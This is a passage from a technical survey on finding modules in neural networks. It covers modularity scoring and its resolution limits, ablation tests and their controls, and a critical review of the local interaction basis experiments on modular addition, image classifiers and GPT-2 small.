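The right side shrinks as the whole graph grows, even if nothing changes near the two modules. In a large enough graph, a single weak edge between them will cause them to be merged. Fortunato and Barthélemy found in *Resolution limit in community detection* that a module is most likely to contain smaller, undetected modules if it has about $\sqrt{2L}$ internal edges or fewer, where $L$ is the number of edges in the graph.

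The standard illustration is a ring of cliques, groups in which every node is connected to every other, with a single edge linking each clique to the next. With 30 cliques of five nodes, treating each clique as a module gives a $Q$ of 0.876, but merging neighbouring cliques in pairs gives 0.888. With 20 cliques, keeping them separate scores higher.

Feature graphs are large enough for this to matter. About 57,000 edges appeared in at least two samples of the GemmaScope graph, which puts $\sqrt{2L}$ at about 340. The coherent groups found by hand in that study had five to nine latents, and nine latents have at most 36 edges between them. In the larger graph, maximising modularity could easily merge such a group into a bigger module if the group had a few edges to its neighbours.

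Most software offers a resolution parameter $\gamma$, which multiplies the chance term:

$$Q_\gamma=\sum_c\left(e_c-\gamma\,a_c^2\right)$$

A higher $\gamma$ gives more and smaller modules. In the ring of 30 cliques, the separate cliques score higher than the pairs whenever $\gamma$ is above 1.36. Kumpula, Saramäki and colleagues note in *Limited resolution in complex network community detection with Potts model approach* that no principle is known for choosing $\gamma$ in advance. The study of neuron communities in Llama-3.1-8B uses a range of values.

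A single value of the resolution parameter $\gamma$ may not be enough to recover all the modules in a graph. Lancichinetti and Fortunato (2011), in *Limits of modularity maximization in community detection*, found that a low $\gamma$ merges small modules and a high $\gamma$ splits large ones. In test networks with modules of very different sizes, no value of $\gamma$ recovered the planted modules, even where other methods found them easily.

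Traag, Van Dooren and Nesterov (2011), in *Narrow scope for resolution-limit-free community detection*, proposed an alternative score called the constant Potts model (CPM). It replaces the random graph with a fixed cost for each pair of nodes in a module:

$$\mathcal{H}=\sum_c\left[E_c-\gamma\binom{n_c}{2}\right]$$

Here $E_c$ is the edge weight inside module $c$ and $n_c$ is its number of nodes. The parameter $\gamma$ now acts as a threshold on density, the edge weight per pair of nodes. Merging two modules raises the score only if the density between them is above $\gamma$. Two neighbouring cliques of five have one edge among the 25 pairs between them, so CPM merges them only if $\gamma$ is below 0.04, however many cliques are in the ring. Leiden can maximise this score too.

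Traag and colleagues call a method resolution-limit-free if its modules stay optimal when we cut some of them out and analyse them as a separate graph. CPM has this property, but $Q$ doesn't. *Axioms for Distanceless Graph Partitioning* (2023) points out that the property also holds for a method that reports each connected piece of a graph as one module, which would return the entire ring as a single module. A resolution-limit-free method is therefore consistent between large and small graphs, but may still find the wrong modules.

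CPM has drawbacks for feature graphs. Its $\gamma$ has the same units as the edge weights, so rescaling the weights changes the modules unless $\gamma$ is rescaled too. CPM doesn't correct for node strength, so a hub feature counts the same as any other. It also treats same-layer pairs as missing edges. In a module with five features in each of 12 layers and every possible edge between adjacent layers, the density between the upper and lower halves is $25/900$, so any $\gamma$ above 0.03 would favour cutting the module in two. Counting only pairs in adjacent layers would remove this problem.

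### Features that belong to several modules

Louvain and Leiden put each node in exactly one module, whichever score they maximise. But a polysemantic neuron may take part in several unrelated computations, and several mechanisms may use the same general feature. If a feature has equally strong edges to two modules, its assignment can depend on the order in which the algorithm visits the nodes. Ablating the module that contains the feature will then also damage the other module, so two mostly separate functions may look entangled.

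Some methods find overlapping communities. Lange and colleagues' version of $Q$ also lets a neuron be divided between modules, with shares that add up to 1. This describes a shared feature better, but the researcher then has to decide how to ablate a feature that belongs only partly to a module.

### High scores without real modules

A high $Q$ can arise by chance. Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral showed in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks* that random graphs also have divisions with high $Q$. The null model gives the expected score of a division chosen in advance, but the algorithm searches a huge number of divisions and reports the one that best fits the graph, including its chance patterns of edges.

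*Partitioning and modularity of graphs with arbitrary degree distribution* estimates that the maximum $Q$ of a random graph is roughly proportional to $\langle\sqrt{k}\rangle/\langle k\rangle$, where $k$ is a node's number of edges and the angle brackets are averages over nodes. This ratio is 0.1 if every node has 100 edges and 0.5 if every node has 4. Raising a cutoff removes edges, so it can raise $Q$ a great deal even if all the edges are noise.

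A graph can also have structure without having modules. A chain of 100 nodes has no natural place to cut, but dividing it into ten pieces of ten gives a $Q$ of 0.81. SAE latents that carry the same information from layer to layer form such chains.

The chain also shows why modules can be unstable. Shifting all nine cuts along by five nodes lowers $Q$ only from 0.809 to 0.804, but it separates half of the pairs that shared a module. Good, de Montjoye and Clauset showed in 2010 that many graphs have an enormous number of quite different divisions with scores close to the maximum, and often no clear best one. A small change in the data, or a different random seed, can then produce different modules with almost the same score.

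### Controls for a reported score

The most important control is to compare the score with scores for randomised graphs. Each randomised graph needs the same search for the best division as well as the same thresholding. The type of randomisation determines what the comparison tests:

- Shuffling each feature's activations separately tests whether the features are related at all. Almost any real relation will pass, including a chain.
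- Rewiring the edges between each pair of layers while keeping every node's strength tests whether there is structure beyond strong and weak nodes.
- Building the graph from an untrained network of the same design tests whether training produced the modules.

Researchers should report the size of the difference in $Q$ as well as its statistical significance. Newman and Girvan estimate an error for $Q$ by leaving out edges one at a time, and they report $Q = 0.72\pm0.02$ for a network of physicists who had written papers together. That error reflects uncertainty about the edges and doesn't correct for the search over divisions.

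Stability needs a separate test, in which researchers can repeat the clustering with different random seeds, data samples and nearby values of $\gamma$, then compare the modules. A common measure is the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical divisions and about 0 for unrelated ones. It is 0.43 for the chain before and after the shift, although the two modularity scores are almost equal. If only some modules recur across runs, those are the ones worth ablating.

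Comparisons between networks also require the same kind of edge. Researchers should report each score with the number and sizes of the modules, the null model, the value of $\gamma$ and the software. Implementations of Leiden differ, at least in speed. *GVE-Leiden* (2023) reports an implementation that runs 22 times as fast as the original program and 50 times as fast as the version in igraph, a widely used graph library.

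## How ablation tests whether a module is a separable function

To find out whether modules do separate jobs, researchers have to intervene on them and see how the network's behaviour changes, because a high and stable $Q$ describes only the graph. The main tests are for necessity, sufficiency, selectivity and double dissociation.

### The tests and their controls

To test whether a module is necessary, researchers remove it and measure how far performance falls. Removing any large group of neurons does some damage, so they also remove random groups of the same size from the same layers and compare the results. If removing the module does more damage than removing almost any of the random groups, the network relies on it more than on a typical group of that size. The test doesn't show what the module does, or whether it does only one thing. If the module fails the test, either the network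 makes little use of it on the data tested or other parts make up for its loss.

Matching random groups to a module by size and layer may not be enough in a sparse dictionary. Ablating a module of latents that fire on 10% of tokens will usually do more damage than ablating a random group of latents that fire on 0.01%, so the random groups should also match the module's firing frequencies. Another control tests the whole division at once by shuffling module membership within each layer, so that every module keeps its size but gets different members.

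A sufficiency test keeps the module and removes the rest of a stated part of the network, such as all the other neurons in the same layers. If the network still performs the task, the module contains everything the task requires from that part. One control keeps random groups of the same size. Another keeps nothing in that part, because if the network still performs the task, any module would pass. A failure is hard to interpret, since the module may perform its own function but depend on general-purpose features outside it.

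A module can be sufficient for a function but not necessary, for example when a second module also contains a full copy of that function. When a task needs two modules in sequence, each is necessary but neither is sufficient.

A module that every task needs will also pass a necessity test, which is why selectivity matters. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this with six tasks and five language models of up to 4 billion parameters. They didn't cluster a graph. For each task, they selected the parts of the model that ranked in the top 10% by attribution on at least half of 1,000 examples. If $\Delta_A^B$ is the fall in accuracy on task $A$ after removing the parts selected for task $B$, and there are $n$ tasks, their specificity gap is

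$$\Delta_A^A-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{B\neq A}\Delta_A^B$$

Both terms concern the same task, which helps because any damage may reduce performance more on a hard task than on an easy one. When the parts were whole MLP blocks and attention heads (the parallel units of an attention block), the gap averaged only 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points, depending on the attribution method. Yet for most tasks, removing these parts did more damage than removing random parts of the same number and type. When the parts were single MLP neurons, the gap was 29.4 or 26.8 points. The same models can therefore look entangled or separable depending on the size of the parts. However, the neuron sets typically covered only about 4% of the neurons that ranked highly on any one example.

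A selectivity test covers only the tasks that researchers try. A module that passes when tested on addition and grammar might still be essential for subtraction. If a module fails, it may perform several functions, or the chosen tasks may share a step.

Double dissociation requires two modules and two tasks. Removing the first module has to hurt task 1 much more than task 2, and removing the second has to do the reverse. If only the first result appears, task 1 may simply be more fragile, but a difference in fragility can't produce both results. The control is to repeat the measurements with many pairs of random groups, since some pairs will show both results by chance.

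Even a double dissociation doesn't prove that there is a boundary between the modules. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) cites a 1993 result by Plaut and Shallice, who found that graded damage can produce a double dissociation in a network without separate modules. For example, suppose a layer has ten neurons, and neuron $k$ contributes $k$ units to task 1 and $11-k$ units to task 2. Removing neurons 8 to 10 takes away 49% of task 1's total but only 11% of task 2's, and removing neurons 1 to 3 does the opposite, even though the contributions change gradually across the layer and no boundary divides it into modules. Researchers can check for such a gradient by also removing groups that straddle the supposed boundary and seeing whether the damage to each task changes gradually or abruptly from group to group.

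### Zero, mean and resampled ablation

An experimenter can't remove a neuron without putting some value in its place. Zero ablation uses zero, mean ablation uses the neuron's average over a dataset, and resampled ablation uses its value on another, randomly chosen input. Suppose a neuron has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and a later part of the network simply needs its value. The average squared errors are:

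| Ablation | Error | With $\mu=10$ and $\sigma=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | $\mu^2+\sigma^2$ | 101 |
| Mean | $\sigma^2$ | 1 |
| Resampled | $2\sigma^2$ | 2 |

Nearly all the damage from zero ablation here comes from removing a constant that later layers depend on, not information about the input. Mean ablation keeps the constant, but the mean may be a value that never occurs, as when a neuron is always either −1 or 1. It also leaves in place whatever the reference inputs have in common, so it tests only what varies between them. Resampled ablation uses only values that do occur, but it inserts information about a different input. When resampling a whole module, the experimenter should take every member's value from the same input, because otherwise the combination may be one that the network never produces.

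The choice between zero ablation and mean ablation matters much less for an SAE latent that is usually zero than for neurons and attention heads, because zero is a normal value for the latent and its mean is close to zero.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that ablation does damage. Deletion removes information about the input, and spoofing inserts misleading information. To separate them, they replaced each component's output with a constant trained to do as little damage as possible. Such a constant carries no information about the input, so any extra damage from another method must come from spoofing. They tested attention heads and MLP blocks in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification (IOI), a task in which the model has to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. For the median component, the trained constant did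 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resampled ablation and 33% as much as mean ablation, so by this measure spoofing caused most of the damage from all three standard methods.

Spoofing also distorts sufficiency tests, because these tests replace so much of the network. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that maintaining good performance required keeping more components when the rest were set to zero than when they were set to their mean values.

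The choice of ablation method doesn't always change the conclusion. Li and Subramani's findings on selectivity held when they repeated their zero-ablation tests with mean ablation. Accuracy losses under the two methods had a correlation of 0.97 for heads and blocks, and 0.80 to 0.86 for neurons.

Zero ablation, however, can make damage look selective when it isn't. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) studies language models that classify statements as true or false, and pairs each statement with a near-identical one of the opposite truth value. It expresses each ablation of a neuron as a dose, where +1 is the neuron's normal value, −1 is its value on the partner statement, and 0 is the midpoint. Suppose a neuron is 4 on true statements and 2 on false ones. Setting it to its mean of 3 gives a dose of 0 on both and removes the distinction. Setting it to zero gives a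 dose of −3 on true statements, far beyond the value for false ones, and +3 on false statements, which exaggerates the normal signal. The model may then classify every statement as false, which would make the neuron appear to matter only for true statements.

### Compensation and redundancy

Other parts of the network may compensate for an ablation and hide its effect. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known case in GPT-2 small. On the indirect object identification (IOI) task, three attention heads help write the correct name to the output. Removing all three lowers the model's preference for the correct name over the wrong one by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the three heads together with the backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

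A necessity test would therefore underrate the three heads, and it would miss the backups if they were tested one at a time. Gong and colleagues first remove the three main heads, then measure how much the effect of removing each remaining head grows. This ranked a known backup above another head about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best attribution method applied to the intact model. Researchers must already know the main heads to use the removal method.

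The same approach can show whether a module's members are redundant. If a module contains two copies of a feature, removing either one alone changes nothing, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that neither belongs there. Removing the second copy after the first shows what both do.

Ahmad and colleagues dispute that backups switch on when something breaks. They varied the strength of their intervention on the one or two neurons that mattered most for the true-or-false task, and measured how much 81 later neurons and directions contributed to the answer. In 68 cases, the contribution changed roughly linearly with the strength of the intervention. Of these, 52 opposed the main signal and 16 reinforced it. The opposition is already present in the intact network, so removing the main signal also removes the opposition to it, which looks like repair. The researchers selected these later neurons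 and directions because their weights promoted or suppressed words for truth and falsity, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere.

Ablation can measure a module's net effect or its direct contribution, and researchers need to say which one they measured. Suppose a module adds 10 to the score of the correct answer, and a later module responds by subtracting 4. Removing the first module lowers the score by 6, which is its net effect. If the experimenter also freezes the later module at its normal value, the score falls by 10, which is the first module's direct contribution. Gong and colleagues removed the main heads and froze the backup heads at their normal outputs. This sharply reduced the preference for the correct name, which confirms that the backups had been compensating.

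### Clustered neurons against random groups

Hod and colleagues ran an early set of necessity and selectivity tests in their comparison of weight and correlation graphs. They divided small networks into 16 clusters of neurons and large ones into 32, zeroed the weights into and out of each cluster, and ranked the damage against that from doing the same to 19 matched random groups.

To combine the ranks, they turned each into a percentile $p_i$, where a low value means more damage than the random groups did, and averaged $-\log p_i$ over the groups. This Fisher statistic would be about 0.98 if the clusters were no different from random groups, and it rises if unusually many of them rank near the top. For selectivity, they did the same with the difference between the most and least damaged image classes. The table gives the results for graphs of the whole network:

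| Network and images | Damage, weight graph | Damage, correlation graph | Selectivity, weight graph | Selectivity, correlation graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, digits | 2.13 | 1.46 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Convolutional, digits | 1.29 | 1.73 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| VGG, small photographs | 1.50 | 1.40 | 2.12 | 0.97 |
| VGG-16, large photographs | 2.54 | 1.89 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| ResNet18, large photographs | 1.42 | 1.30 | 1.13 | 0.92 |

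Both kinds of graph produced more groups that caused severe damage when ablated than chance would, but the typical group was often little or no more damaging than a random one. On a separate measure of average damage, where random groups score 1, groups from the correlation graph scored 1.13 in VGG-16 and 0.88 in the fully connected networks. Clustering therefore found some important groups but did not divide the whole network into important parts.

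The 2.12 for a weight graph is the main exception to the mostly negative selectivity results. But the average group in that condition was much less selective than random groups, so a few very selective groups must account for the 2.12. Image classes may also be the wrong tasks to test, because a group that detects curves could have a distinct function and still affect every class.

Nineteen random groups are too few to establish that any particular cluster is important. A cluster that matters no more than a random group still has a 1 in 20 chance of doing the most damage, so about five out of 100 such clusters would come first by luck. The researchers also removed only one layer's share of a cluster at a time, so they never tested the whole of a module that spans several layers.

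Redundancy could also explain some of the damage. Clustering tends to put near-copies of a neuron together, so removing a cluster may delete every copy, while removing a random group leaves some behind. One of Hod and colleagues' arguments against this is that correlation graphs, which should group copies most readily, didn't produce clusters whose removal did more damage. They also retrained the small-photograph networks without dropout or a penalty on large weights, which should reduce redundancy. But their paper reports identical numbers for two different kinds of test on the retrained networks, so at least one set is wrong and the retraining provides little evidence against redundancy.

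### Networks trained to be modular

The interventions in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, by Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle, gave much cleaner results, but on networks that the researchers had trained to be modular. The networks chose moves for an agent in a small grid. Each had two hidden layers of 32 neurons, and the researchers gave every neuron a position in space. During training, they penalised each weight according to its size and the distance between the neurons it connected, and regularly swapped neurons' positions to shorten the strong connections. They then pruned the weakest weights.

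At the penalty where modules became visible, the networks had about 90% to 97% fewer parameters than networks trained without the penalty. The agents' success fell by about 12% in the two tasks with moving obstacles, and by 0.8% in a task that required reaching one of two keys.

The researchers found the modules with their extended Louvain algorithm, which merges modules partly to match groups of correlated neurons. To disable a module, they set all its parameters to −50. They then ran the agent for 10,000 episodes. In a network for a three-dimensional grid with moving obstacles, each of the three modules turned out to control one axis of movement:

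| Module disabled | Up/down moves | Left/right moves | Forward/backward moves | Episodes won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 43% | 36% | 77% |
| Module 0 | 41% | 53% | 6% | 40% |
| Module 1 | 23% | 6% | 71% | 45% |
| Module 2 | 6% | 23% | 71% | 53% |

This has the form of a double dissociation, extended to three modules. In a network trained on the key task, disabling one module reduced up/down moves from 51% to 2%, and disabling the other reduced left/right moves from 49% to 3%. A network trained with a weaker penalty was less cleanly divided. One module still controlled almost all the up/down moves, but disabling the other reduced left/right moves only from 50% to 28%.

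The figures are less conclusive than they look because the shares of moves must add up to 100%, so when one kind of move disappears, the others become more common whether or not the agent still makes them well. Soligo and colleagues point out that the share of remaining moves that ended in failure fell. But an agent with a disabled module wanders for longer, so each move is less likely to end the episode, whether in success or failure. With module 0 disabled, the share of left/right moves that ended in failure fell from 8.3% to 2.5%, while the share that ended in success fell from 21.7% to 1.2%. Some of the drop in success is unavoidable, because an agent that rarely moves along one axis often can't reach the goal. A better test would use only episodes that require no movement along the disabled axis.

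Setting a module's parameters to −50 is also an extreme intervention. The modules appear to include the outputs for their own moves, and such negative weights into an output can suppress that move directly, whatever the rest of the module does. When the researchers instead reversed the sign of every parameter in a module, the three-dimensional agent won only 9% to 39% of episodes. In the network with the weaker penalty, reversing signs did less harm than setting parameters to −50. The two interventions therefore don't give a consistent measure of a module's importance. The researchers report no comparison with random groups of neurons.

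Still, the experiments show that a detection method based partly on activity can find functional modules when they exist. They provide little evidence about ordinary networks, which are trained without a penalty on long connections and often on tasks that don't divide along axes.

### Modular structure without specialised modules

Training a network to have modular connections doesn't always produce specialised modules. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) reports that enforcing clusterability concentrated the weights inside modules but lowered accuracy, and the modules didn't develop meaningful roles in the task.

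Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, measured how modular a network's connections need to be for its modules to specialise. They built networks from two halves of 100 neurons each, with every possible connection inside a half and an adjustable fraction $p$ of the possible connections between halves. Each half received a different handwritten digit. The network had to output one digit if both were odd or both even, and the other digit if not. Each half could specialise in its own digit and send the other half only the information about whether that digit was odd or even.

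Because the researchers set the modules themselves, no clustering algorithm could get them wrong. The modularity score is

$$Q=\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1-p}{1+p}$$

which runs from 0 when the halves are fully connected to 0.5 when they are separate. The researchers measured specialisation in three ways: how well a retrained output layer could read each digit from one half, which weights a search selected as useful for each digit, and how each half's activity changed with each digit. At a $Q$ of 0.35, where about 18% of the possible connections between halves exist, the halves showed little or no specialisation. By the first and third measures, specialisation began to rise only above 0.49, when fewer than about 100 of the 10,000 possible connections in each direction remained.

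Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, repeated the experiment with 25 neurons per half and added an ablation test. They trained a single output layer to read the digits from both halves, then blanked one half and measured which digit the network read less accurately. Specialisation by this measure also rose sharply only near the maximum $Q$, and it was still weak across most of the range above 0.4.

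Newman and Girvan's range for strong community structure starts at 0.3, so a network that scores in that range may still have almost no division of labour. The exact thresholds won't carry over to other networks, because $Q$ can exceed 0.5 when there are more than two modules. This version of $Q$ also ignores the strength and use of connections, so an interaction graph of the same networks might score differently.

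Specialisation also depended on several conditions other than $Q$. The halves specialised more when they had fewer neurons or fewer connections between them, and less when the two digits tended to be the same. Specialisation also changed as the network ran. With many connections between the halves, it dropped as soon as they began to communicate, so an ablation test could find two specialised modules at one step and two general-purpose ones at the next.

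## Modules in the local interaction basis experiments

In May 2024, Bushnaq and colleagues published the first experiments to combine attribution edges, logarithmic weights and Leiden clustering on whole networks. They built LIB graphs of two language models, small image classifiers and small transformers that add numbers. The researchers have since moved on to other methods, but the experiments are still useful because the addition task has a known solution to check the modules against.

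For comparison, the researchers also built graphs from principal components alone, without the LIB's rotation towards the next layer. If that rotation helps, the LIB graphs should need fewer edges and divide more cleanly into modules.

### Modular addition

In modular addition, the network adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by a fixed number, here 113. For example, 100 + 50 gives 37. Bushnaq and colleagues trained five copies of a one-layer transformer, each from different random starting weights, on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. All five learned to answer every sum correctly.

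Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, had already worked out how a transformer of this design solves the task. It represents numbers as angles, like hours on a clock face, so that addition becomes rotation:

1. The embedding, which turns each input number into a vector, converts $x$ and $y$ into the sines and cosines of the angles $2\pi kx/113$ and $2\pi ky/113$. The whole number $k$ is called a frequency.
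2. The attention and MLP blocks combine these with identities such as $\cos(A+B)=\cos A\cos B-\sin A\sin B$. The result is the sine and cosine of the angle for $x+y$.
3. For every candidate answer $c$, the output layer computes $\cos(2\pi k(x+y-c)/113)$, which reaches its maximum of 1 only at the correct answer.

With a single frequency, the best wrong answer scores almost as high as the correct one. The network therefore uses several frequencies and adds up their scores. Different frequencies favour different wrong answers, so the correct answer gets a clear lead. With equal weight on each frequency, the scores are:

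| Frequencies | Correct answer | Best wrong answer | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.002 |
| 36 and 38 | 2 | 1.96 | 0.04 |
| 36, 38 and 49 | 3 | 2.48 | 0.52 |

The main network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Most of its neurons could each be described well with a single frequency. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it.

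This gives a known answer to check the clustering against. The computations for different frequencies run in parallel and need to combine only at the output, where the network adds their scores. A good method should therefore find one module per frequency. Each module should have up to two features per layer, because describing an angle takes both a sine and a cosine.

The graphs were sparse enough to make this plausible. In one of the five networks, keeping 99.9% accuracy took 133 edges across the attention layer and 82 across the MLP, whereas two layers of 128 features could have more than 16,000 edges between them. An earlier version of the basis, which uses effects on the final layer instead of the next one, needed 131 and 82. The LIB needed fewer edges than principal components across attention in all five networks, but across the MLP in only three.

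The LIB was better at leaving out directions that later layers don't use. Among the 25 most important features between attention and the MLP in each network, about 14 principal components had incoming edges but no outgoing ones, compared with 3 LIB features. But the LIB was not clearly better at isolating individual sine or cosine terms. Of the 30 most important LIB features in each network (ten in each of three layers), between 13 and 18 had at least 90% of their variance explained by a single term. Principal components did about as well in four networks and much worse in the fifth.

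Clustering then gave the expected modules in one network, mostly separating its most important frequencies (49, 38 and 36). Bushnaq and colleagues say they cherry-picked this network as the simplest of the five. They also lowered the resolution parameter $\gamma$ from its default of 1 to 0.5, which favours larger modules. The modules in the other networks were less clear-cut, and the researchers concluded that their modularity algorithm "does not achieve our goals reliably".

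The need to adjust $\gamma$ is a serious limitation, because the researchers could recognise a good value only by knowing which frequencies belonged together, and nobody would have that kind of knowledge about a network they didn't understand. The researchers also don't report a numerical measure of how well the modules match the frequencies, or the modularity scores of randomised graphs. The successful case therefore shows that the method can recover a known division, but not how often it would do so on new networks.

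The researchers didn't ablate any of these modules. An ablation test for separable functions could have been misleading, because every frequency contributes to every sum. In the table, removing frequency 49 leaves the correct answer ahead on all sums but cuts its lead from 0.52 to 0.04. The module has a distinct role in the algorithm, but removing it would not impair some sums and spare others. A better test would remove one module and check whether its frequency, and no other, disappears from the output scores.

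### A feature for animals and vehicles

The image classifiers sorted small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes. Each network had two hidden layers of 60 neurons. Their test accuracy ranged from 46.6% to 48.4%, only a little better than the 41% of a linear classifier working directly on the pixels. The researchers expected such networks to rely on simple cues such as hue and brightness.

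Here the LIB needed fewer edges than principal components did between every pair of layers in all five networks. About 25 edges per pair of layers were enough to keep accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original, although 3,600 edges are possible between the two hidden layers alone. The drawn graph still looked fairly dense because many edges the network didn't need were large enough to see.

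One path of thick edges ran from the pixels to the output, with one feature in each layer. On inspection, these features distinguished animals from vehicles. The researchers used the AUROC to measure how well the feature in the final layer did this. The AUROC here is the probability that a randomly chosen animal scores higher than a randomly chosen vehicle. The feature alone reached 0.932, almost as high as the 0.946 from summing the network's output probabilities for all animal classes and all vehicle classes. Principal components spread the same information over several directions.

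However, the correct category explained only 54% of the feature's variance. The rest could have been noise, or the feature could have had a second function. To find out, Bushnaq and colleagues replaced the feature's value on each image with its average over all images of the correct category. This raised the network's accuracy on the ten classes from 47.6% to 54.6%.

Supplying the correct category could by itself explain this gain. The network's output probabilities give the right category for 88.2% of images and the right class for about 54% of those ($0.476/0.882$). If correcting the category brought the remaining images up to the same rate, overall accuracy would also be about 54%, close to what the researchers observed. The variation that the intervention erased therefore seems to have contributed little. A useful control would be to set the feature according to the category the network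 predicts, which would erase the same variation without providing the correct category.

The experiment is good evidence that the network represents the category along this direction and that later computation uses this feature. But it is not evidence of a module, because the researchers noticed the path in a drawing of the graph and report no clustering result for these networks. The path could also be a chain that carries one piece of information from layer to layer, like the chains of near-identical SAE latents in language models.

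They also did not test whether the path performs a separable function. It probably doesn't, because the network has to get the category (animal or vehicle) right to choose any of the ten classes correctly, so removing the path would damage performance on all ten. One could test this by removing the path and having the network choose only between two animals or between two vehicles. If it still chose accurately, the path would be separable from the finer distinctions.

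### Dense graphs in language models

The two language models were GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers and 85 million parameters, and TinyStories-1M, which has 8 layers and a million parameters and generates simple children's stories. In GPT-2 small, the researchers could remove 80% to 95% of the edges across an attention or MLP layer while raising the loss by less than 0.1. An increase of 0.1 means the probability the model gives to the correct next token typically falls by about 10%.

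Removing 95% of the edges still leaves many. If two layers have 768 features each, keeping 5% to 20% of the edges leaves each feature connected to an average of 38 to 154 features in the next layer. The image classifier needed only 25 edges in total between two layers. In GPT-2 small, principal components gave graphs almost as sparse as the LIB's, which were slightly sparser in some early attention layers and most MLP layers. In TinyStories-1M, the LIB's graphs were sparser in every attention and MLP layer.

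Two parts of the graph had an obvious interpretation, and both complicate clustering. The first is layer normalisation. The researchers gave its shared divisor a separate node (the variance node) and split each normalisation into two steps, one that computes the divisor and one that applies it. As a result, almost every feature connected only to its own copy in the next layer, apart from edges to and from the variance node.

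This makes normalisation easier to read, but the variance node still connects to every feature, so it has to belong to one module while interacting with all of them. The one-to-one edges are also a problem, because long chains of them can give a high $Q$ without any real modules, and they make up most of the connections in four of the six sets of edges in each transformer block. Anyone scoring these graphs would need to merge the copies first or compare the score with that of a control graph containing the same chains.

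The second complication is that the four most important LIB features in the middle of GPT-2 small mostly encoded token position, which explained about 97% of their variance. One indicated whether the token was the first in the sequence, another increased steadily with position, and the other two rose and fell in waves. The first two had strong edges to most of the features coming out of the attention block, and the first-token feature also had the strongest edge to the variance node.

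These edges probably reflect real computation, because attention often depends on position and GPT-2's activations are unusually large at the first token. But they connect parts of the network that may otherwise interact little. Averaging by root mean square may exaggerate the effect, because it gives extra weight to a feature that makes a large contribution at only one of a sequence's 1,024 tokens.

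Bushnaq and colleagues could make little sense of the rest of the graph. One feature was most active on the first token of surnames and brand names, but also on text that didn't fit this description. Another had its highest values on the word "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card, which didn't explain its moderate values. Principal components were about as hard to interpret.

The researchers report finding no evidence of modularity in either language model, and in their summary they call the work "mostly a negative result". They don't report modularity scores for these graphs or compare them with controls. Their conclusion seems to rest mainly on the graphs being dense and on their failing to interpret them by hand, which doesn't prove that the models have no modules.

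### Why the method found no modules

Bushnaq and colleagues think the most likely reason is superposition, which the LIB can't handle because it never has more features than a layer has dimensions. They chose this restriction to start with the simplest theory and to try something other than the sparse dictionaries that many researchers were working on.

A small example shows how superposition could make a LIB graph dense. Suppose a layer with two dimensions stores three features, in directions 120 degrees apart, and only one is active at a time. The next layer has three ReLU neurons, each of which responds to one feature. If the nodes are the features, the graph has three separate edges and divides into three modules. If the nodes are instead any two perpendicular directions, the graph has at least five edges, and at least one direction connects to all three neurons, so the graph no longer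 divides into separate modules even though the computation is the same.

This explanation fits the contrast between the networks. Modular addition with five frequencies needs only about ten directions, which fit easily into 128 dimensions, while a language model has to represent far more concepts than it has dimensions. The theory behind the basis is also compatible with this explanation. In their companion paper on degeneracy, Bushnaq and colleagues derive the basis by assuming that activations and gradients vary independently and that layers are largely independent. They suggest that dropping these assumptions may require more features than dimensions. Still, language models differ from the toy networks in many other ways, and the experiments didn't vary the number of features while holding the rest of the method fixed.

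Too little data is a weaker explanation for the lack of modules. For GPT-2 small, the researchers computed the principal components from 50,000 sequences but the rotation towards the next layer from only 500, which still took about 24 hours on a high-end graphics processor. For TinyStories-1M, they used 50,000 sequences for the rotation, about 20 times as many tokens, and the LIB's advantage over principal components was more consistent. More data may have helped, although the smaller model may also have been easier to analyse. But TinyStories-1M showed no modules either. The researchers decided against a larger run on GPT-2 small because even if removable edges had risen from 80% to 90%, the graph wouldn't have been useful to them.

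In a discussion of the summary by Bushnaq and colleagues, a reader suggested another cause, that gradients could miss important interactions in attention. Attention uses a softmax function to divide its weight among tokens, and when nearly all the weight is on one token, small changes have almost no effect. Someone replied that taking gradients along a whole path from a baseline had given similar results, which makes this explanation less likely. Missing interactions would also make a graph too sparse, so they could not explain the density.

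The clustering method may also be at fault. In the modular-addition experiments, it clearly found the known modules in only one selected network out of five, so its failure to find unknown modules in a language model is weak evidence that none exist. The problem could be the score, the logarithmic weights or the features themselves, since many of the important LIB features mixed several sine and cosine terms. Clustering features with known frequencies, using the same edges and score, would have helped to separate these possibilities.

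Finally, there may be no modules, which Bushnaq and colleagues allow for in their theoretical argument. A language model might need position, grammar and topic for almost every prediction, which would leave few natural boundaries between modules. The results are compatible with this, but they don't support it over the alternatives. Superposition is the most plausible single explanation, because it would account for both the dense graphs and the hard-to-interpret features. Unreliable clustering could easily have hidden modules as well.

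The researchers didn't ablate whole candidate modules in any of the four kinds of network, though this would have provided better evidence. They ablated features and edges to see how many the network needed, and they corrected one feature in the image classifier. The guide to their code, *rib (LIB)*, lists scripts for ablating directions and edges but none for modules. So even for the best result, the modules for separate frequencies, the evidence is only how the features look.

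### From activations to parameters

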